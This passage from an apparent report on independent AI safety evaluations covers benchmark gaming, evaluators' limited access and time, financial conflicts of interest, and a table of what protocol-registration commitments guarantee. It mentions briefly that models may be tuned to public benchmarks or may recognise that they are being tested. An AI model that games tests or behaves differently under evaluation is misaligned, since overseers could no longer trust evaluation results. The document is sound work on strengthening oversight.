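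Hardware certificates have the same weakness, because a developer could prepare for the questions on a public benchmark and still earn a genuine score. Even Luck and colleagues' proposed remedy guarantees good behaviour only on fresh data of the same kind as the test data, and real attackers can choose a different kind.

### Access and money

Most of these supplements require the developer's cooperation. An outside evaluator needs time with the model before release, and often needs its logs, internals or fine-tuning service. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least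 20.

Registration can help an evaluator that gets too little time to test a model. If its published protocol needs 20 days and it gets four, readers can see which adversary classes it couldn't test, and the developer can't claim a pass. But an evaluator that embarrasses a developer this way may not get access to the next model, so it has a reason to register a smaller, easier test from the start.

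Evaluators can face similar financial pressure even without a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

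No law requires outside evaluation, although the EU's AI Act recommends it for large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would change the balance of power. A mandate with a minimum testing period would at least stop developers from favouring whichever evaluator asks for the least time. Paying evaluators from a fund that an independent body distributes would be safer than paying them through a contract with the developer.

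### What each commitment guarantees

The table assumes that the evaluator has carried out each commitment as described in the earlier sections.

| Commitment | What it shows | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a content hash of the protocol | The revealed protocol is the one that the evaluator hashed | The hash function is secure, the hash covers every file that affects the verdict, and the evaluator reveals the files | When the evaluator wrote the protocol, whether the test is any good, and whether anyone ran it |
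| Post the protocol publicly with an independent timestamp | The protocol existed by a given time | The witness is honest, and other evidence shows that the test came later | Private practice runs, hidden rival protocols and invented results |
| Disclose every deviation | How the test differed from the plan, and whether the differences changed the verdict | The evaluator noticed and logged every change, including who had seen which results | Hidden or undetected faults, and flaws in the original plan |
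| Never drop an adversary class after the results are in | Every listed class counted towards the verdict as planned | The protocol defines each class precisely, and the attackers made a full effort | Attackers nobody listed, harms too rare for the number of attempts, models that recognise the test, and later changes to the product |
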